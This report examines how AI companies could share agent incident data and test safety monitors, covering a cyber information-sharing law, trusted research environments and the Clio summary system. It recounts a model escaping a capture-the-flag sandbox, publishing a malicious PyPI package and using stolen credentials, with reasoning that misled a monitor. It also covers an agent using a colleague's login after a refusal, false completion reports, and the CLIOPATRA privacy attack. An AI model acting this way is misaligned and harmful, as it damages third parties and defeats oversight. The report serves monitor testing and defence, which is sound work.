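All these protections depend on whether an agent's misbehaviour is a "cybersecurity threat". The Act defines one as an action on or through an information system that may result in "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. It excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The definition does not mention a human attacker, but Congress wrote it with attackers in mind. The table below gives a plausible reading for four cases.

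| What happened | Is it a cybersecurity threat under the Act? |
|---|---|
| An attacker's email makes an assistant leak private data | Yes, since there is an attacker and a flaw to exploit |
| An agent publishes malicious software and uses stolen credentials on a stranger's system | Probably, even if no person wanted this |
| Ines's agent uses Tom's login and deletes bookings | Arguable |
| An agent falsely reports that it has finished its work | No |

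In the third case, a company could argue that the agent got around a refusal and damaged the clinic's data. A sceptical judge might reply that an "effort to adversely impact" data requires intent to harm, and the agent was trying to repair an export. Many of the events flagged in Google DeepMind's monitoring involved overeager agents, so this uncertainty affects some of the most common cases.

A company can reduce the legal risk by sharing only a general description. Two sentences about an agent, a refused login and a colleague's password contain no messages and identify nobody, so the company may not need the Act's protection to share them, though its contract with the customer might forbid disclosure. The Act matters more if the report includes excerpts from the trajectory. For members in Europe, EU data protection law would still apply to any excerpt that identified someone.

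The Act is also only temporarily in force. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a September spending bill extended it to 11 December 2026. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035, but that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a House bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act to 19 March, and that the Act has lapsed a few times in two years. Companies that plan to share incident reports regularly should write an agreement that still works if the Act expires, and check the Act's status before each exchange that depends on it.

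### An agent uploads a malicious package

Anthropic's July 2026 incident disclosure gives a good idea of what a report needs to contain. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests and, nine days later, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which also encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews. OpenAI's report had led Anthropic to find harm it had not known about, which is what ISACs are supposed to achieve.

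In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a fictional company and said there was no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, there was. Anthropic later published an analysis with numbered actions, so the run can be followed almost step by step:

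| Actions | What the model did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet with credentials it had found during the exercise |
| 60–69 | Decided to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software |
| 85–560 | Tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and briefly tried to get money to pay for one |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which outside machines installed |
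| 1456–1560 | Collected credentials and used them on a real company's system |
| 1685–1881 | Worked on a second malicious package until the session timed out |

The model had read that a user at the fictional company regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI. It registered the name so that the target would install its code, but 15 outside machines installed it instead. Anthropic believes the machines all belonged to security firms that scan new packages in isolated environments. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

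Throughout the run, the model described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. In its July report, Anthropic largely accepted this and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, after more experiments, the company had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless. Anyone who built test cases from the first report might have labelled the run as an honest mistake. Testers who use shared reports should therefore record which version they used and check for corrections.

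The July report did not name the package, but a member of an online group that tracks AI agents worked it out. The journalist Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, checked the answer against public records. Those records show that PyPI quarantined the package within 18 minutes and that one common installation tool downloaded it 19 times that day. Anthropic had given the number of machines and said that the package was up for about an hour. The public records were a useful check on the company's account, but they also show how easily outsiders can fill in a missing name. A report about Ines that omitted her name but gave the exact time of forty deletions might still identify her to someone who could see the clinic's booking system.

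### Turning the report into a monitor test

The public AI Incident Database has an entry on the incidents that lists the organisations and AI systems involved and collects 16 reports. It dates them to 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them, although the package appeared on 18 July. Another company could learn from the entry that the incidents happened, but it would need considerably more information to test a monitor on them.

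| Fact | Why the test needs it | In this incident |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions and permissions | To decide whether an action was unauthorised | A fictional target, no stated limits on which systems to attack, and a claim that there was no internet |
| Tool calls and results, in order | To give the monitor something to read | A public transcript of 1,881 actions |
| The agent's reasoning | To find out whether it misleads the monitor | Repeated claims that the internet was simulated |
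| The first clearly harmful action | To judge whether a flag came in time | The decision by action 69, publication around action 1,400 |
| The actual harm | To label the case and rate its severity | 15 installations and entry into one live database |
| What existing monitors did | To see whether the case is a difficult one | Some caught it and one missed it |

Anthropic supplied nearly all of this because the run was a test and contained no customer's mail. If the trajectory came from a real user, a company could normally share only the last three rows and a description of the others. The recipient would have to invent the tool calls and reasoning, and the invented version might be easier or harder for a monitor than the original.

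The agents' reasoning turned out to be the most important part of the transcripts. Anthropic ran several monitors on the incident transcripts, and one new monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the run, caught every incident except the malicious package. It missed that one because the model's reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. A company that received only a list of actions could not have tested for this weakness.

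A tester with the full transcript can run a monitor on it twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without. In Anthropic's experiments, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown individual tool results and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times. A monitor might likewise judge the evidence better without first reading the agent's reasoning.

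Testers also have to decide what counts as catching the incident. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous cyber activity flagged the run within its first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. That early flag is weak evidence that the classifiers can recognise a harmful action in an ordinary coding session. Anthropic therefore scored the actions separately. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and any one of those flags would have ended the session.

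Anthropic's auto mode instead denies single actions without ending the session. After a denial, the agent learns the reason and can try something else. Anthropic found that auto mode would have caught the package incident but would mostly have failed to block the actions in another of the three incidents. A shared report should state whether a monitor stopped the run, denied one action or alerted a person, and at which action. An alert that reached a reviewer at action 69 would have left more than 1,300 actions in which to prevent publication. A monitor run on the transcript the next day could have helped only with the cleanup.

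### How much a reported incident can establish

Even a perfect report provides only one test case. A monitor with 5% recall would catch a randomly chosen incident one time in 20, so catching one incident shows with 95% confidence only that recall is above 5%. To show with the same confidence that recall exceeds 80%, the monitor would have to catch 14 out of 14 incidents. Those incidents would also have to be a random sample of all the harm that occurs, which reported incidents never are.

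Testers can make more cases from one report by changing the repository, the target or the agent's excuses. Anthropic did something similar when it rebuilt the situation in a simulation to compare its models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, which would give a tester about 120 harmful trajectories. A monitor that flagged 114 of them would have a recall of about 95% on this kind of incident. But all 120 would come from one scenario, so the figure would be almost no help in predicting whether the monitor would catch an agent that misuses a colleague's password. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake.

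A company can apply the same method to a competitor's report. Anthropic built a simplified version of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and found that none of its production models carried out the attack, but a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic was testing models, but a company could also use trajectories like these to check whether a monitor detects the attack.

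Once a case is public, monitor developers can train on it or write a rule for it. Anthropic reports that its newest blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built those monitors recently and described them a month after its first disclosure, so their success is weaker evidence than if their designers had not known about the incidents. A fairer test would use a reported incident that the monitor's developers had not yet seen, or variants kept secret from them.

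Testers cannot measure a monitor's false alarm rate from incident reports, because the reports contain no ordinary traffic. A monitor that flagged every trajectory would pass every test built from them. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for example, would have stopped all three of the main incidents, but the company does not use them during cybersecurity evaluations, where they flag too much. Members of a sharing body could help a little by exchanging harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones, such as a developer publishing a new package to PyPI, but they would still have to run the monitor on ordinary traffic to measure its false alarm rate.

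Testers cannot tell from incident reports how common a failure is. Ten reports of agents borrowing passwords might mean that agents do this often, or that one company looks for it more carefully than the others. A company with a poor monitor may find few incidents and appear safer than a competitor that finds and reports many. To estimate how common a failure is, testers need to know how many trajectories each company examined, how it chose them and how much harm its search would have missed.

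The last of these is hard for even the company itself to find out. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which it found while preparing files for outside investigators. Anthropic had transcripts to search and a good reason to search them. If Ines never asks how her agent got into the clinic's database and the monitor did not flag the run, the company will have nothing to report, and no other company will test its monitor on what happened.

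## Working on the data inside a trusted research environment

To find harm that nobody reported, somebody has to examine ordinary traffic, including runs like Ines's that raised no alarm. Medical researchers have a similar problem, since they may need millions of patients' records to find a rare side effect, and few patients want their records copied onto university laptops. In a trusted research environment, researchers analyze the records without copying them and leave with tables of results.

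### The Five Safes

Organisations that run these environments usually plan them around the Five Safes, a set of questions about the project, the people, the data, the setting and the outputs. The questions on the framework's website, Five Safes, are written for any confidential data. The right-hand column below applies them to agent trajectories.

| | What the host asks | In a monitor test |
|---|---|---|
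| Safe projects | Is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible? | Does measuring recall justify reading people's mail? |
| Safe people | Will the users handle the data properly? | Who labels the trajectories, and does any of them work for a competitor? |
| Safe data | Could the data reveal who someone is? | Almost always, even without names |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? | Can the monitor, or anyone using it, send text to the internet? |
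| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal something about a person? | Which counts may leave, and how small may they be? |

A host weighs the five answers together. Five Safes gives the example of a file that anyone may download. Its publisher can't control who uses it or why, so all the protection has to come from anonymising the data. With trajectories, the host has to be strict about who reads them, on what machine, and what they take away, because anonymising a run like Ines's would remove the evidence of what the agent did.

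### OpenSAFELY, from application to results

OpenSAFELY is a trusted research environment for patient records held by England's family doctors (GPs). A team at the University of Oxford built it. The university says the platform was used to analyse 17 million patients' records during the COVID-19 pandemic and now covers tens of millions. According to OpenSAFELY, analysts at 30 organisations had used it for more than 200 projects by spring 2026.

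Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a blood pressure drug makes older patients fall more often.

1. She submits a proposal. Oxford's Bennett Institute checks that it is complete and feasible, and NHS England decides whether to approve it. OpenSAFELY announced in 2026 that NHS England would charge £25,000 per project.
2. She qualifies as a user. OpenSAFELY's *Glossary of terms* says that full users must work or study at a UK-based organisation, log in from within the UK and complete a course on handling confidential data.
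3. She writes her analysis code on dummy data, which has the same structure as the real records but describes nobody.
4. She submits the code, and it runs on the real records in the data centres where GPs' software suppliers already keep them. A public log shows that the run took place, and OpenSAFELY later publishes the code.
5. She views the resulting tables on a secure server and asks to release them. Two trained checkers examine them before anything leaves.

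Researchers using OpenSAFELY never see a patient's record. The platform removes names and addresses but doesn't rely on this to protect patients, because someone could still find a celebrity's entire record by searching for facts reported in newspapers.

Checkers are needed because tables can also reveal private information about individuals. Researchers must blank out every count of seven or fewer and round the rest. Suppose one table shows 12 patients with a rare illness in June, and another shows 11 in July, after one of them has moved away. Anyone who knows who moved can tell that this person had the illness. Rounded to the nearest five, both counts become 10. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* added the rounding rule because a checker can't remember every earlier release that someone might compare with a new one.

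Researchers often get these rules wrong. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 30% of rejections to unrounded counts and another 20% to badly handled small counts. Checking doesn't take long. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, with 91% of reviews finished within seven days. Checkers timed 75 reviews, and about 55% of those took under ten minutes.

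Getting access takes much longer. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes waiting times for its own research environment. In the year to September 2026, the median project took 50 working days to be approved, and the median wait for data after that was 17 working days. The total of about three months is acceptable for a study of blood pressure, but an AI company may have replaced its monitor by then.

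Access also depends on whoever holds the data. As of January 2026, researchers could not use the records held by Optum, one of the two largest suppliers of GP software, because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. Each GP practice also decides whether to take part, and more than 80% had agreed by January, according to the minutes of OpenSAFELY's oversight board (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The minutes also record an effort to renew an NHS contract before it expired in November.

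### "How People Use ChatGPT"

*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024) found that, as of August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Nicholas urged companies to try sharing them and suggested data clean rooms as one way to reduce the risk to users. He expected companies to resist, because researchers might find that people use the products harmfully or that the products work less well than advertised.

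A year later, OpenAI's economists and outside colleagues published "How People Use ChatGPT", which is still the nearest precedent for a monitor study of this kind. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, they took about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and removed identifying details. AI classifiers then sorted the messages by topic, by whether they were about work and by what the user wanted. The researchers saw only the categories, not the text.

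The researchers also wanted to know how use varied with people's jobs, which meant combining ChatGPT data with employment data. They did this in a data clean room, where an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. They got no results for groups of fewer than 100 people, so they could compare managers with engineers but could not look up the owner of a two-person software firm.

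In AI auditing, "clean room" often means something less restrictive. Brundage and colleagues use the term for any isolated environment in which people analyse sensitive information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a clean room where evaluators work on a virtual desktop with the clipboard and screen capture disabled, which is closer to a trusted research environment. A contract that grants testers "clean room access" should therefore state whether they may read trajectories or only count them.

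The study's outside co-author, the Harvard economist David Deming, never handled the data. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief economist proposed the project to him while he was visiting the company. Deming could help choose the questions and challenge the interpretation. But he could not check that the sample was random, that the classifiers had sorted messages correctly or that nothing was missing, so his co-authorship adds little assurance on those points.

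That is acceptable for a study of what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI has only a modest stake in whether 73% or 70% of messages are unrelated to work, and a classifier that mislabels one message in 50 would hardly change the answer. A company has a much larger stake in its monitor's recall, and in the earlier example one wrong label in 2,000 reduced measured recall from 80% to 14%. A monitor study in which nobody reads any of the data would therefore be much weaker than the ChatGPT study.

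Outside academics worked on Meta's study of the 2020 US election without access to the raw data. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) includes an interview with Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed the project for more than 500 hours. The academics took no money from Meta and controlled the design and interpretation. Meta's researchers sometimes shared a screen so that the academics could watch an analysis run. Wagner considered the work trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other projects should copy it.

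Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer other information. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have supplied a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was secrecy or a misunderstanding. Either could easily happen in a monitor test. An outsider who asks for "all monitored trajectories" might receive exactly those and never learn that one group of agents has no monitor.

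OpenAI has since set up a regular programme for outside economists. It offers a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The economists do the analysis themselves, which is an improvement on 2025. But OpenAI says it "will not under any circumstances be sharing conversation data", and researchers have to coordinate publication with the company. Safety researchers in a similar programme could measure coverage or time to detection, but not recall. In its 2026 pilot for outside researchers, Anthropic limited its right of review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

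### A monitor study in such an environment

In the earlier example of a month with 1,000,000 trajectories, the monitor flagged 80 of 100 harmful runs, and an AI judge helped people find most of the 20 it missed. To repeat this test inside a trusted research environment, the testers have to arrange four things.

**Loading the trajectories.** Only the company can load the trajectories, because nobody else has them. Staff who didn't build the monitor should first list every agent run in the month, with a fingerprint of each record. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the record's text, and it changes if anyone edits that text. The company gives the testers this list, without any of the records' content, before the study begins. The company then can't drop or edit a run unnoticed after the testers start finding misses, though it could still have left runs off the original list.

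OpenSAFELY brings the researcher's code to the data using a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A monitor could go in the same way, with its prompt, threshold and version number fixed. Researchers could first use public coding sessions, such as those in SWE-chat, as dummy data to find bugs.

The monitor's underlying model also has to run inside the environment, because calling it over the internet would send every private trajectory out. Existing hosts forbid this. ONS does not allow researchers to import or export machine learning models. UK LLC, which holds health and survey records, has banned pre-trained models and their weights from its environment "under any circumstances", though it expects to relax the rule.

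A trusted research environment has good reason not to let models out, because a model trained on private records may memorise some of them. It has less reason to keep out a model that only reads the records. The host could load the monitor in a form that nobody can retrain, cut off its network access and delete it when testing ends. The company that owns the model would also have to agree, and few developers will give a university the weights of their best model. Testers outside the company may have to settle for monitors built on openly available models.

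**Labelling.** OpenSAFELY's researchers can work without seeing patient records because each diagnosis is already a code in a table. No such code marks a run in which an agent misused a password, so people have to read some trajectories. In the earlier plan, they read about 1,600. If two people read each trajectory and each reading takes five minutes, this comes to about 270 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work for one person. The readers should not know which runs the monitor flagged, since that could influence their labels.

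The readers could be company staff, vetted outsiders or one of each. With a mixed pair, every disagreement shows where the company and an outsider judge harm differently. Readers from a firm that sells monitors would see how a rival product fails, so the firm would need a "clean team", which Brundage and colleagues describe as people who see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

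**Releasing counts.** OpenSAFELY's rules have little effect on the main result. Rounding to the nearest five leaves the count of harmful runs caught at 80 and raises the count of misses found from 18 to 20, which lowers recall from 82% to 80%.

More information is lost from the details. Suppose that in 9 of the 18 misses the agent used someone else's credentials, in 5 it deleted data and in 4 it leaked private information. Only the first count could leave the environment, rounded to 10, so readers would not learn about the other two weaknesses.

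Hiding small counts is a bigger problem when they come from random samples. Suppose people also label 10,000 random unflagged runs and find one miss. The rules would hide that number, so readers would know only that it was seven or fewer. Seven misses would scale up to about 700 in the month's traffic, so recall could be anywhere from 10% upwards. A single total from 10,000 runs, with no breakdown, reveals very little about anyone. Before the study begins, testers should ask the host for an exception or for permission to add random noise to the number instead of hiding it.

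Text should stay inside the environment. The monitor's explanation of why it flagged Ines's run would probably quote Tom's email, and an error log might contain any part of the record. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* allows error logs to be released only in exceptional circumstances, with every unnecessary item deleted. Testers can instead write their own short description of each common failure and have it checked before release, as a table would be.

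### Passwords, length and people who never agreed

Ines's trajectory contains a login to a clinic's live database, which a labeller or anyone who broke into the environment could use. Health records are sensitive, but reading one doesn't give anyone access to the hospital's computers.

A program can replace credentials with placeholders before people read the run. If each credential always gets the same placeholder, such as "administrator login 1, from person 2's email", a reader can still tell that the agent took a colleague's password. The monitor should read the original, because it might behave differently on the altered version. Such programs miss some credentials, so the environment still needs strict access rules.

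The host's records can leak too. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) studied platforms that host AI applications and found that Hugging Face and Replicate showed the running logs of public applications to anyone. It also found credentials inside containers. If a monitor logs each suspicious passage, the log is as sensitive as the trajectories. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends logging everything an evaluator does without capturing credentials, which takes some care when the evaluator's work involves reading them.

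Agent runs are also very long. The malicious package run that Anthropic published had 1,881 actions, too many for anyone to judge in five minutes. At twenty minutes per reading, one person would need more than six months to produce the 1,600 labels. A summary would save time but might leave out the one line that makes a run harmful.

The length of the runs also makes computing expensive. An analysis of coded health records can run on ordinary processors, while a monitor built on a large model needs specialised chips. If the average run contains 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text), a million runs contain 50 billion. At a dollar per million tokens, one pass by the monitor would cost $50,000, and the judge's pass would cost another $50,000.

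The hardest problem is that the data includes people who never agreed to its use. UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework* excludes "free text" fields that could contain personal details, but a trajectory is almost entirely free text. GP practices can decline to take part in OpenSAFELY, but the clinic in Ines's inbox can't decline to have its messages used.

An AI company could copy OpenSAFELY's public log by publishing a page for each study that lists its purpose, who had access, when code ran and the code itself. Journalists, regulators and customers could then object while the study was still running, which they can't do with monitoring today, although the log would not amount to the nurse's consent.

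### Choosing a host

| Host | Trust | Cost | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company | It controls the data, the machines and often the release of results | Lowest, since the data and models are already there | It keeps its existing duties and must justify letting outsiders read content |
| A university | It can rerun the analysis and publish without the company's help, unless the contract says otherwise | High, as it needs secure storage and specialised chips | It usually becomes a controller under the GDPR, and a court could demand its copies |
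| A public body | It has established vetting, but some users won't want the state to hold their mail | Public supercomputers exist, though few can take sensitive data yet | It needs a legal power to hold the data, and American law restricts what companies may give governments |

SafeInsights, an American education research project, leaves students' data with online learning platforms, so private records don't have to be transferred. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) explains that researchers send their code to a platform, which reviews it, runs it on the data and reviews the results before returning them. But an AI company that reviewed results about its own monitor could delay or withhold an embarrassing number by calling it a privacy risk. Having independent checkers review the results, under a contract that lets them refuse release only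 for privacy reasons, would largely prevent this.

Britain has the most developed public system, though its rules don't fit company data. The accreditation scheme is based on the Digital Economy Act 2017, which covers de-identified data held by public authorities (ADR UK, 2024). Ines's trajectory is in a private company's records, so the scheme doesn't cover it. ONS does let researchers bring in outside data if a project needs it, but they can't bring in the monitor. The company would have to run it elsewhere and supply the scores, and the researchers would have to trust the company's account of how it produced them.

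A host could still ask for accreditation as evidence of training. For full accreditation, ONS requires either a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics content, or three years of quantitative research experience. Applicants take a course on data security and safe outputs and pass a test. Accreditation lasts five years, and a public register normally lists everyone who has it. People who don't qualify can get provisional accreditation for three years under a supervisor from the same organisation.

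This training teaches researchers not to publish a count as small as three, but not how to notice that an agent has used someone else's password. A monitor study needs both skills on the team, though not in every member. A good security engineer without a suitable degree might qualify only provisionally.

New facilities may make a public host more practical. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes FRIDGE, a system for extending an existing research environment onto Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer. The original environment keeps control of the data and the users. The supercomputer supplies an isolated area that runs approved containers and has no direct public connection. In a separate trial, the same team set up AI model hosting on the machine, intended for the AI Security Institute's researchers.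 A monitor study would need both the isolated area and the model hosting, and the team says the underlying service needs further development before routine use.

Data can be stored on a machine whose operator can't read it. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a plan at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS in which the institution that owns the data keeps the encryption keys, so the centre's staff can't read the data. An AI company could use a similar arrangement to work on public machines without giving a government access to its customers' mail. But if only the company held the keys, it could end the study at any time.

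Another route would be an intermediary with the legal power to demand data, which no host in the table has on its own. A report published by the UK government on access to online services' data considers a trusted third party that vets researchers and provides secure access.

The company's own system is probably the best place to run a first study, if outsiders do half the labelling, independent checkers approve the outputs and the contract guarantees publication. Moving a million private trajectories to a university would make the analysis more independent, but it would also create new legal duties and a second copy to protect. The university would still receive only what the company chose to send.

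### Whether the company loaded everything

If the environment works as intended, outsiders can confirm which version of the monitor ran, on which records and with which code. They can also confirm how readers reached their labels and that the published figures follow from those labels. Another team could repeat the whole calculation.

None of this reveals what the company left out. Suppose monitors caught 80 harmful runs in the loaded data and missed 20, but the company's list omitted a new product that no monitor covers, where agents produced another 60 harmful runs. The study's recall figure of 80% would be correct for the data it had, but recall across all the company's agents would be 50%.

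Facebook made a mistake of this kind in a huge dataset on how people used links on the site, which it had given to a research group called Social Science One. In September 2021, the company admitted that it had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. Researchers had by then used the data for two years, according to Feinberg. The gap was discovered through a transparency report that Facebook had published separately in August, according to Engadget, rather than through any check on the dataset itself.

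In an addendum to their study of this dataset, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, so missing data need not be a sign of bad faith. The dataset included only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, and this restriction, which researchers had known about all along, distorted the figure more than the error did. In a representative sample without it, the figure was 2.5%.

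Monitor testers should ask for a written list of everything excluded from the data, including customers with zero data retention, deleted conversations and runs that crashed. They should also compare the number of loaded runs with a figure the company produced for another purpose, such as the number of runs it billed customers for.

Testers could also open ordinary accounts during the month, start 300 harmless agent tasks and later look for them in the company's list. If all 300 appear, the rule of three suggests that the list omits fewer than 1% of runs from accounts like those. This works only if the company can't recognise the accounts. The result would not extend to the private systems of banks and hospitals, where testers can't start runs without a customer's help.

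## Studying conversations through AI-written summaries

In a trusted research environment, people still have to read some users' trajectories to label them. Anthropic has a system that lets researchers study conversations without reading them. An AI model reads the conversations and sorts them into groups, and researchers see only each group's description and size. Anthropic introduced the system as Clio in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

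### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Suppose a researcher wants to use it to find out what agents do when a system refuses them access.

1. The researcher writes that question, and a model answers it for every conversation in the sample, leaving out personal details. For Ines's run, the answer might be "The agent found a colleague's login in old email and used it."
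2. Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without personal details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions for private information, and Clio removes any that contain it.

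Researchers can also ask questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, and Clio simply counts the answers.

These steps remove a lot of private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, details that could identify a person or a small organisation appeared in about 10% of the conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. But an AI model did the checking, so these figures depend on how well it recognises such details.

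Clio identifies topics fairly accurately. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 chats on 20 known topics, and Clio matched 94% of them to the right one. For chats about harmful subjects, it matched 84%. People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main error was leaving out some topics when summarizing long conversations that covered several.

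That is a bad sign for summaries of agent trajectories, which are often far longer than chats. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* notes that the consequences of an agent's bad early decision may appear only many steps later. A summary of Ines's run could easily mention the repaired export and omit the borrowed login.

### Three outside studies of Claude

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside teams use the system to investigate their own questions. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, published in August, Anthropic says it believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

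| Team | Conversations | Subject | Results by August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | Chats on Claude.ai | How people and Claude divide up work, and where this goes wrong | People directed the work in nearly three-quarters of chats |
| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | Chats on Claude.ai | How people feel while using Claude | Early results link users' moods to Claude's behaviour |
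| METR | Sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | How much time coding agents save | Early results suggest newer models save more |

METR's study was the only one about an agent, and none of the three tested a monitor.

The teams never saw any conversations. For *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had a model answer 17 questions about 249,834 chats and gave the Stanford team the results as 891 groups of chats. Each group came with a description, the number of chats, and a breakdown of the model's answers to the other questions. The researchers could report that about half of all chats contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, but they acknowledge that they could not examine how individual conversations unfolded.

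The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's staff revise a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams couldn't, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review after each revision. They practised on WildChat instead. Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations for each question and compared their labels with the model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the questions until all the labels matched. Ten conversations is a very small test, because even a model that labelled ten new ones correctly could still have an error rate of about 25%.

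Some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading groups on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had distorted them. Anthropic found that problem by reading the group descriptions, but a subtler mistake could go unnoticed because nobody checks the groups against the conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives more detail on what the company left out. The samples contained no conversations from business plans or from customers who build on Anthropic's models through its developer interface. If Ines's company had a business account, her run could not have been in any of the studies. Anthropic also removed or edited 2% to 3% of the groups, mainly those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It had good reason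 not to publish these, but they would be among the most useful data for testing a monitor.

### What the privacy audit tested

Before releasing the results, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from them. The lab, which specialises in finding privacy weaknesses by attacking systems, had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit. Anthropic gave the lab the groups it was about to publish and a list of the harms it wanted to prevent, such as linking a named person to a conversation or revealing a company's unannounced plans.

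The lab did not identify anyone, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. Larger groups would make the results safer but would also hide more of the uncommon failures that monitor testers look for.

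The audit is good evidence that an outsider could not easily identify people from these results. But the lab worked with finished groups, so it did not test whether someone could make Clio reveal more by adding conversations before the analysis.

### CLIOPATRA

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. They mixed invented medical chats with real chats from WildChat, then tried to learn each invented patient's illness by inserting more chats that Clio would group with the patient's, so that Clio's description of the group would reveal the illness.

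They assumed that the attacker:

- knows the patient's age, gender and at least one symptom;
- has a list of the illnesses the patient might have;
- knows which models Clio uses and how small a group can be;
- can open some accounts and insert chats;
- can read the group descriptions afterwards.

The patient's chat was also always in the sample. The attacker could decline to guess when no description revealed the illness. The table shows how often the attacker named an illness.

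| Models running the copy of Clio | WildChat chats in the sample | Symptoms known | Patients whose illness the attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

With Qwen, an openly available family of models, about 98% of the named illnesses were correct. With Claude, all were correct in the one-symptom test and in the largest sample. The 65% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in Anthropic's system, which uses Claude and much larger samples. But 2% would still be a serious leak if it applied to real patients, especially since the attacker could be sure of the answer.

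Clio's final safeguard, a model that checks for private information, did not stop the attack. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which they had recovered an illness, and it rejected none. It gave more than half of them the best privacy score, often because they contained no names and the age, gender and symptoms seemed too general to identify anyone. Together, those details were enough for an attacker who already knew something about the patient to recover the illness.

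A smaller test is more worrying for agent records such as Ines's, which contain working credentials. The researchers invented 100 chats in which a user asked for an app and supplied a secret access key for an online service. The attack, using Claude models, recovered the key in 56 of them. The users had told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made it more likely to end up in the summary.

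Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. The company acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and listed protections it was considering, including better filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who can use Clio. The researchers doubt these protections will be enough without a formal guarantee like the one in Urania, a similar system that resisted the attack better.

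In an appendix published in August, Anthropic calls this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the trouble. An attacker would not know in advance a study's question or the weeks it would cover. The inserted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough group, and get past automatic checks and the staff who read every description.

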